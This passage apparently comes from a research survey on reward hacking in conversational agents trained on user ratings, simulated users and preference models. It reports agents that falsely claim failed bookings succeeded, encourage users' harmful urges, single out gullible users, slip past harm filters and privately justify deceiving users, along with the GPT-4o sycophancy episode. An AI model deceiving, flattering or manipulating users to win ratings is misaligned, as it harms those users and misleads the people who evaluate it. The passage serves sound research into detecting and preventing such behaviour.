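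Suppose an agent fails to book a flight. If it admits this, the customer can try elsewhere, so the outcome is worth 3 and the customer gives a rating of 3. If it claims success, the outcome is worth 0, but the customer gives an 8. Ratings can also reward overjustification, in which an agent does worse work in order to show more of it, without necessarily lying. For example, one agent might compare twenty fares and find one worth 8, but receive a 6 because the customer sees only the price. Another might compare five fares, describe each comparison at length and find a fare worth 7. The customer, now better informed, gives a 7, so training favours the agent that found the worse fare.

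### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues carried out the main controlled study of what a model learns from feedback with these faults. All the feedback was simulated. The agent began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and another copy of that model usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, though GPT-4o-mini did this in the advice setting. To imitate feedback buttons that few people press, the researchers marked the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest.

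They trained the agent with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. The updated agent then held new conversations, received new ratings and was trained again, until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings across four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the agent learned |
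|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels a strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or hurt someone, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings after a good experience with it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
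| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit is thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained agent calls the plan clever and tells her how to keep anyone from noticing.

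These results depend partly on the simulated users. Williams and colleagues instructed them to like support for their urges, and in the advice setting the harmful action always turned out well. They call this unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can emerge, not how often it would. The booking result depends least on unusual users, since even a sensible customer doesn't see the tool's error message.

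Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned the same kinds of behaviour, so the problem was not limited to one small model. However, the agent gave only one or two replies in each conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the agent did not become significantly more harmful. They expect better training methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this.

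### Finding the two users in a hundred

Most people who seek help with a gambling habit probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users rated sound advice highly, and only a minority, whom the paper calls gameable, still rewarded encouragement. Each conversation opened with a short profile of the user's age, job, history and character, like one a chatbot's memory feature might store. Gameable users had traits that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

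Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. An example with invented ratings shows why the average user's good judgment offers so little protection.

| | Encouragement | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 9 | 5 |
| Other user | 2 | 8 |

If the agent can't tell the users apart and a share p of them is gameable, encouragement earns more only when

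9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.6.

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, an agent that can't recognise them should give everyone sound advice, which gets an average rating of 7.94. An agent that can recognise them can raise the average to 8.02 by encouraging only those users. An operator who watched only the average would hardly notice the change.

The agent also learned to target gameable users from a less obvious clue than gullibility. In a further test, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suspect that the safety-trained model was at first more careful with users described as gullible.

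They also gave both groups identical openings, so the agent had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Removing the profile therefore made the targeting less accurate, which exposed some of the other users to harm.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the agent trained with 2 per cent gameable users from the original model, because they don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Even a sample of real conversations would have to be large to catch it.

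### What safety data and filters achieved

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing existing safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour. They did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the agent safer than it was.

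The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to find and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from learning to claim false success, but the agent learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed these replies, even though it had access to the tool's error message and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. Similarly, after the ETH tutors were penalized for openly leaking answers, they ended up asking questions that contained the answer.

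In therapy talk and politics, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained looked largely harmless, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases among them. The filter checks each conversation separately, while training strengthens whatever the highly rated conversations have in common. That may be a slight tendency towards encouragement that isn't obvious in any single conversation.

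Reading the agent's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let a trained agent write private notes before replying, it almost always used them to justify harmful replies as good for the user, even though its training had not included such notes. Quite often, the notes also showed that the agent was willing to deceive users, supposedly for the users' own benefit.

### Hearts at Meta

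At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model on a million replies to predict whether a real user would give a reply a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and by 28 per cent at the higher one. If the starting rate was about one in a thousand, the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart when they end a chat, so a fond goodbye can earn one regardless of what came before it.

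Both versions scored somewhat lower on the separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness fell more at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both weights. The conflict with safety arose partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the predictor sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the predictor's training data barely helped.

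Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to screen new versions, together with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. In the live test, the predictor still got the direction of the change right after such training, but the test did not show that hearts still indicated satisfaction once the model had learned to invite them.

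### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

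The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including fresher training data and adjustments to memory, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account is an early assessment and doesn't measure how much of the shift came from the clicks, so the episode is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment.

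User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. A small group of users tried it before the launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The company had used people's approval both to train the model and to check it, so a preference for agreeable replies could affect both steps.

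OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that people come to regret, but it won't reveal false beliefs they never question.

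### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Evidence from real conversations shows the same limit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, by their *disempowerment potential*. This is the risk that a conversation gives people false beliefs, replaces their own value judgments or takes over decisions that should express their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

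To study approval, they classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held in every subject area, so friendlier ratings for personal topics don't fully explain it.

Ratings differed more when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. They were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgments that were not their own. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which was often the sign that led the classifier to count a case as harm. In about 50 cases elsewhere in the study, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Most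 people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory still believed it, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down.

The study shows that a reward made only from these clicks would have favoured conversations with risky content on average. It doesn't show that the risky content caused the approval, because people chose whether to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

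Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model chose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore lacked the strong bias one would expect from raw clicks, but it didn't discourage such replies either.

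### Learning from users without rewarding every click

Paid annotators can be fooled too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Much of the appeal of user feedback is that it lets a model adapt to each person, but the same information also lets the model identify people who reward harmful replies. A developer who wants personalized replies can't remove this risk just by deleting user profiles. Even when every conversation opened the same way, the agent still identified most of the gameable users by talking to them.

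Complaints may be safer to use than praise if someone investigates them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users can report faults that no annotator or test designer expected. But in the booking simulation, users tended to give low ratings when the agent honestly reported an error. Training on the thumbs-down alone makes such honest reports less likely, but a developer who reads the log can see that the tool failed and repair it.

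## Using simulated users to supply the reward

Many developers train an agent against a simulated user, so real people don't have to deal with its mistakes while it learns. The simulated user always writes the replies, so it determines which conversations the agent learns from. In some designs it also supplies the score, through a rating, its mood or a test it takes afterwards. The ETH tutors' simulated student both wrote the replies and supplied the score.

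Each role gives the agent something different to exploit. It can learn to send messages that draw unusually helpful replies, or messages that raise the score without making the conversation any better. The training objective in Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *MIMESIS*, slightly simplified, shows where each role enters:

J(π) = the average of R(τ) over conversations τ between the policy π and the simulated user u.

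If u supplies the score, R depends on u. If something else computes R, u still determines which conversations take place.

### Checking the outcome in a database

In customer service, a program can often check the outcome. τ-bench is a collection of simulated shop and airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer with a written request. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to read and change a database. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 165 of these tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer. The reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

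Earlier methods for training agents to use tools often added points for the right format, the right tool name or a successful call. Zhao and colleagues argue that their simpler reward resists hacking because such details earn nothing by themselves, and that it lets the agent reach the outcome in any way. The argument about hacking holds for some tricks that agents learned from user ratings. For example, the booking agents that Williams and colleagues studied got high ratings by claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but a database would show no booking.

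However, a database does not show what the agent told the customer. The original τ-bench also required the agent to mention certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. Their agent could therefore make the right change to an order, ignore the customer's question and still receive the full reward.

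The largest model's success rate rose from 47.6 to 72.6 per cent on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 18.5 to 46.5 per cent on its airline tasks. Nearly half of the first gain and more than half of the second came from imitating example conversations before reinforcement learning began. The training tasks also came from τ-bench, so telecom tasks, which were not part of the training, are a better test of general skill. The success rate on those rose only from 24.8 to 28.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 played the customer in all the tests, which is some evidence that the agent had not merely adapted to GPT-4o, although both models come from OpenAI.

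### An agent that learned its simulator

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested this kind of adaptation directly. They count the database rows that appear in the final state but not in the target state, or the other way round:

DIFF = Σ |rows(final) △ rows(target)|, summed over the tables.

A task succeeds only if DIFF, the number of rows that appear in just one of the final and target databases, is 0. If an order should end up cancelled but the agent leaves it pending, DIFF is 2, because the pending row appears only in the final database and the cancelled row only in the target. The count ignores automatic identifiers and timestamps, since they can differ without affecting the outcome. Training also penalises individual steps that move the database further from the target or break the company's rules, even if the task succeeds.

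Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer both times. They changed only DeepSeek's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The customer was almost predictable at 0.1 and much more varied at 1.0. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned a higher reward and reached it sooner.

When tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent trained with the predictable customer improved on the shop tasks until about step 600 or 700 of training, and then its score fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually scored higher than the other agent.

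The later fall is more informative than the higher training reward, which might only mean that a predictable customer is easier to serve. The agent got worse at serving one customer while it continued to do well with another. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. They infer this from the pattern of scores, which doesn't show what the phrasings were. They regard a higher temperature as only a first step and suggest using several models as customers, giving them varied personalities and having them interrupt or make mistakes.

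### Why a correct check is not enough

The experiment used the same database check for both agents and both customers, and nothing suggests that it gave wrong results. The check can show whether an agent completed the task with a particular customer, but not whether the same messages would have worked with a different one.

For example, an agent might learn to start by asking the customer for every detail of the request at once. A language model playing the customer can supply them immediately because they are written in its instructions. A person may not have the order number to hand, or may not know which details matter. The agent then makes the wrong change, and the database check correctly records a failure, but only after the agent is deployed.

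Phan and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different customers on τ-bench to measure how much the customer affects its success rate. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading commercial models played the customer. With two small models that had not been trained to play users, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people.

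A simulated customer can also cause failures that aren't the agent's fault. If it omits the instruction to send the refund to a gift card, an agent that does everything it was asked still leaves the database in the wrong state. The reward then discourages good work, even if the database check is accurate.

### Rewarding the simulated user's mood

Emotional support leaves nothing in a database to check. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a paper from Tencent, take the reward from the simulated user's feelings. The user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply it reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then answers. If e_T is the score when the conversation ends, the reward is

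r = e_T / 100.

The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score drops to 0.

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score from the user's character, the goal and the conversation so far. This is a weaker sense of "verifiable" than for a database, because anyone can read the reasoning but there is no correct answer to check it against. The score is a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel. Earlier work found that the scores agreed well with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy, but that was before any model had been trained to raise them, and such training can break the correlation.

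On the simulator's own benchmark, training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent, and the model lost little of its mathematical ability. By default, however, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and in light of LOGIGEN, a test with the training simulator is weak evidence that people would feel better too. On everyday small talk, which the training did not cover, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

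Wang and colleagues checked for one shortcut, writing longer replies, and did not find it. Their best model at first wrote shorter replies than a version that did not reason before replying, and its replies grew longer only after its scores were high. But they found that models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic reassurance such as "You're not alone".

Praise and expressions of deep empathy also became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but we would expect the same change in a model that had learned to flatter, and their measurements don't distinguish the two. Someone worried about an exam may feel better after being praised and still not know what to study. The reward measures the feeling at the end of the conversation, so, like a customer's rating before the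 television arrives, it misses what happens afterward.

Making the simulated user stricter did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues built one that accepted fewer of the model's approaches and revealed less about its own feelings and needs. Models trained with it did worse than models trained with the ordinary simulated user, even when the stricter one was used for testing (44.7 compared with 59.6). This is probably because a weak model seldom pleases a strict user, so it rarely learns what works. The models trained with the stricter user also became worse at suggesting solutions, perhaps because few conversations reached the point where the user would welcome advice.

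### Learning to play a user from real conversations

Assistant models are trained to be clear and cooperative, which makes them poor at playing users who are vague or impatient. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the assistants trained with them. They trained the same three-billion-parameter assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. The simulator wrote the user's replies, but the reward came from two language-model judges that scored each conversation.

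One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time, even though its reward had risen during training. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time.

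Suh and colleagues also used a benchmark of real users' requests to test ways of improving the role-playing model. Each figure is the share of comparisons that an assistant won against the untrained one.

| Simulated user during training | Wins |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| With a real person's opening message | 59.9% |
| With real openings and varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

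Enlarging the WildChat simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's share to 75.0 per cent, while using a larger role-playing model barely helped. The WildChat simulator's advantage over the basic role-playing model was greatest in creative writing. It had no advantage in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on following what the user wants.

Suh and colleagues explain the difference by treating the user as the rule that determines what happens after each message. A role-playing model tends to react the same way each time, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that talks with the role-playing model is therefore trained on a narrow range of conversations, much as LOGIGEN's agent was with the low-temperature customer.

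Phan and colleagues trained their simulator to show 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements along the way or declining to answer a clarifying question. When tested with nine other simulators, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. All nine were language models, so the result shows that the skills carry over between simulators, but it is less direct evidence about people than the comparisons by Suh and colleagues.

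### A simulator that fooled its own test

A simulator trained by reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which it can hack. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for conveying the user's whole request and for sounding like a person. The simulator could easily convey everything by reciting its instructions, so they gave it a vaguer version of the request than the one the judge checked it against. To score naturalness, they trained a small classifier to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

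The simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. Gul and colleagues then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that a trick stopped working soon after the simulator learned it. In the final tests, a conversation counted as natural if it fooled at least one of three detectors. To count as usable, it also had to convey at least 80 per cent of the request, end properly and avoid basic faults such as repetition.

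| Training | Natural | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real users only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Then rewards with a fixed classifier | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Then rewards without naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Then rewards with a retrained classifier | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Using the fixed classifier was worse than using no naturalness reward. Retraining the classifier mostly preserved the naturalness that the simulator had learned by imitation, while the other rewards made the simulator better at conveying requests. Some artificial patterns remained. The strictest detector, trained separately on each simulator's output, gave real users an average score of 96.4 out of 100, the imitation-only simulator 25.3, and the final simulator 9.4.

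The classifier also reads only the user's messages. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because their style revealed which conversations were simulated. A simulated user can therefore pass with messages that sound human but respond to the assistant in ways that people wouldn't. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has a similar limit. Its test on task-oriented conversations measures human-likeness and similarity to real replies, but not whether the user's goal was met.

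### Which errors change what the agent learns

A simulator used for training has to reproduce how people's responses change with the agent's actions. Suppose an agent can ask for all the details at once or ask one question at a time, and we compare how well each approach works with people and with two simulators. The numbers are invented.

| | Everything at once | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|
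| People | 50% | 70% |
| Simulator A | 75% | 95% |
| Simulator B | 70% | 50% |

Training with Simulator A produces the right habit even though its success rate is 25 points too high, because a constant error cancels out in GRPO's comparisons. Simulator B matches the average success rate with people, 60 per cent, but training with it produces the wrong habit. A realistic average success rate, like the one Phan and colleagues aim for, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the right habit. It still has some value, since an agent that succeeds almost every time has few failures to learn from.

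How human a simulated user sounds matters only indirectly for training. A simulator with stilted grammar could train a good agent if it simulated confusion at the same messages that confuse people. If it responded as though every message were clear, it could train a bad agent even with perfectly colloquial language.

### A chess student that responds to its tutor

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, comes closer to measuring responses to an agent's actions. It trains student simulators for chess, English writing and mathematics, first on many students' pooled records and then on each student's own. It evaluates them on *behavioural fidelity*, which is how well the simulator reproduces what the student did, and *guidance responsiveness*, which is how often the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's explanation.

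In chess, the trained simulators chose the same move as the real player 52 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 given a description of the player. This comparison somewhat favours the simulators, because their prompt also listed likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human play. After reading guidance, the simulators found the correct move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4.

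The second measure counts a response as right if it matches the chess engine's best move, which doesn't establish that real players would respond that way. Language models wrote the chess guidance, so there is no record of what the players would have done after reading it. A student that scored perfectly on this measure would always understand the guidance, which real students don't, and a tutor trained with one could be rewarded for hints that would puzzle a person. Yang and colleagues argue that a tutor's training needs to reflect whether its help moved the student towards the right answer, and that collecting real responses to every kind of help would be expensive.

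They then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. Each episode starts from a real player's mistake. The tutor writes one explanation, the simulated student chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures the improvement in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If q_wrong and q_post are the values of the old and new moves, the basic score is

m = tanh((q_post − q_wrong) / 500),

with the difference limited to 1,500 either way. An improvement of 500 centipawns, worth five pawns, scores 0.76. Two factors between 0 and 1 then multiply the score. One falls if the explanation departs from the preferred style, which was to teach through questions, and the other falls if it misdescribes the board. With factors of 0.67 and 0.74, the 0.76 becomes 0.38.

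When the student's move gets worse, multiplication also shrinks the penalty, for example from −0.76 to −0.38. A harmful explanation that misdescribes the board is therefore penalised less than an equally harmful one that describes it correctly.

Eight competitive chess players rated explanations from three tutors without knowing which tutor had written each one. All three tutors had first learned to imitate example explanations, and two then went through reinforcement learning.

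| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor scored highest on every measure, but the better simulated student may not be the main reason. The tutor gained most in accuracy and in personalisation, which the players judged for a student who liked to be taught through questions. Its reward included two extra factors for exactly these qualities, and the reward for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 did not. On the quality of guidance, which neither factor targets directly, it led the GPT-5.4 tutor by 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues say the factors require access to the simulator's internal workings, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't provide. But they could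 have added separate classifiers for style and board errors to both rewards, which would have shown how much the simulated student contributed.

The players judged explanations, and nobody measured whether learners improved. Evidence is missing on how real students respond to different kinds of help with the same mistake. Researchers could collect it by randomly giving students who make the same mistake a question, a hint or a full explanation. They could then check whether the simulator predicts how the students' next moves differ. Ordinary chat records are a poor substitute because the help an assistant gave depended on who was asking and what had gone wrong. They also contain few examples of the unusual messages an agent may discover during training, so a simulator has little data for predicting how people would react to them.

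## Using judges and preference models to score conversations

A chess engine can measure whether a student's next move is better, and a database shows whether an order has changed, but counselling has no such check. Its benefits may appear months later and in private, and therapists may disagree about what they are. Designers of counselling agents therefore often use a model to score replies. They either train the model to imitate people's assessments or prompt it to check replies against a written description of a good one. The score can be computed for every reply during training, but it measures how good a reply looks to an assessor, which may differ from what it does for the person who receives it.

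### Preferences and rubrics

A preference model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, gives each reply y to a conversation x a score r(x, y). Under the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer the first of two replies is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. The people who choose don't have to explain why, so the preference model can learn to recognise qualities that are hard to put into words, such as tact. It can also learn to reward other traits that accompany those qualities. If psychologists choose tactful replies and those replies are usually longer, the model may reward length.

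A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight w_k. An LLM judge decides whether a reply satisfies each criterion (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0), and the reward is the weighted share satisfied:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

A reply that satisfies criteria with weights of 5 and 3 and misses one with a weight of 2 scores 0.8, and anyone can see which criterion it missed. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and experts may apply it differently. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating models' replies, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. They argue that preference models remain valuable for such tasks, and studied what happens when a counselling agent trains on one.

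### A counsellor that learned to say "Okay"

The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, already adapted to clinical use. It read a conversation between a counsellor and a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The preference model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and it picked the preferred reply in 78.5 per cent of test pairs. The policy was trained for 200 steps, and in each step it wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

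To check the policy independently, Baldo and colleagues used *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient, the policy acts as the counsellor for ten turns, and another model rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The test is difficult, and the 12 leading models that Pombal and colleagues tried averaged below 4.

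The preference model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. The replies also grew longer, and many ended with a question that offered the patient two options.

A single reply of this kind isn't necessarily bad, since a counsellor may well say "Okay" once. But the preference model scores one reply at a time, so it can't penalize the policy for opening most of its replies this way. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the policy wrote short stories and a public preference model scored them. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

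### Penalties that change during training

In Dynalize, a cyclical method, Baldo and colleagues kept the preference model as the main reward and added penalties for bad habits as they appeared.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, the *proposer*, reads 32 recent replies with their preference scores. Labels show which replies scored above the average of their group, since those are the ones training will reinforce.
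2. The proposer looks for a flaw that the preference model seems to reward. It describes the flaw precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply, and must have found it in replies to at least two different conversations.
3. If no existing penalty covers the flaw, the new one joins the active list. Each cycle adds at most one.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every new reply against the whole list.
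5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies shows the flaw any more.

The reward at training step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_PM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y),

where r_PM is the preference model's score, h_j is 1 if the judge finds flaw j and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the penalties active at that step. The penalty weight λ was 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but begins with filler and asks two questions at once, while another scores 1.0 and has no listed flaw. The first now earns 1.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so training favours the second. A habit can still survive if the preference model rewards it by more than λ times the rate at which the judge detects it, as with the penalty for answer leakage in the ETH tutor.

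The proposer found 20 flaws in the counselling replies, including asking several questions in one turn, restating the patient's words at length before asking anything, explaining the science behind a simple exercise, and telling patients what they had just realised before they had said it. Over 90 per cent of the replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of these flaws, and the average was more than four, compared with fewer than two when penalties were used. The "Okay" openings spread at first under Dynalize too, and declined only after a penalty for them was added.

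In one conversation, a person says that irritation "kinda took over". The counsellor trained without penalties retells the person's week, praises them for noticing the triggers and lists techniques to try at a family brunch. The counsellor trained with penalties asks what that looked like in the moment.

With penalties, the MindEval score reached 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps. The preference model's score ended slightly lower, at 0.92 compared with 1.00.

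| MindEval criterion | No penalties, best point | No penalties, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

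The last criterion, which measures formulaic language, accounts for about half of the decline without penalties and about half of the advantage with them. Many of the penalties target formulaic language. On the other four criteria, the policy with penalties averaged 3.89 at the end, while the policy without them averaged 3.79 at its best point. The penalties clearly prevented a decline, but there is weaker evidence that they produced a better counsellor than stopping early would have. A developer who wants to stop early also needs an outside measure, such as MindEval, to know when to stop.

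The proposer model also played the patient and rated the conversations on MindEval, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the flaws it had named. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations, and the final advantage was at least as large (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45). The comparison covers only one reported run of each kind and 50 patient profiles, and no real patient took part. The conversations and the preference model are private, so outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment. Four of the five authors work for the company Sword Health, and three of those four helped create MindEval.

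### Two remedies that did not stop the hacking

A preference model that is given the policy's earlier replies might penalise the repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the policy hold a conversation with a simulated patient in which it replied up to four times. The preference model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for the whole conversation. Without penalties, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the preference score kept rising. The policy showed some of the same habits as before, including stacked questions. With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

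The other remedy was to correct the preference model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during training. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and a high score from the original model, and the rejected reply had at least one flaw. They trained a new preference model on the original data plus these pairs. A policy trained with the new model also improved on MindEval at first and then got worse.

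Most of the habits it learned were new. Some replies were now single words or fragments, such as "Night.", which the proposer flagged as dismissive. The corrective pairs had mostly trained the preference model to reject padding, so it may have started to score short replies too highly, though Baldo and colleagues did not test this explanation. On ordinary test pairs, the old preference model was 78.5 per cent accurate and the new one 78.6 per cent. A developer relying on that test would not have seen that either model could be exploited.

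Dynalize's penalties are only as good as the proposer's judgment. The proposer could penalize restating what a client has said, which is a standard counselling technique, or reassurance, which sometimes helps. It is told to be conservative, but Baldo and colleagues don't report having clinicians review the list. The method also responds to a habit only after it has appeared in several replies, so it would probably miss rare but dangerous advice.

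### What a small judge let through

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, saw cruder exploits when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model compared each prediction with what the person had said and gave points for similar meaning and for including all the relevant information.

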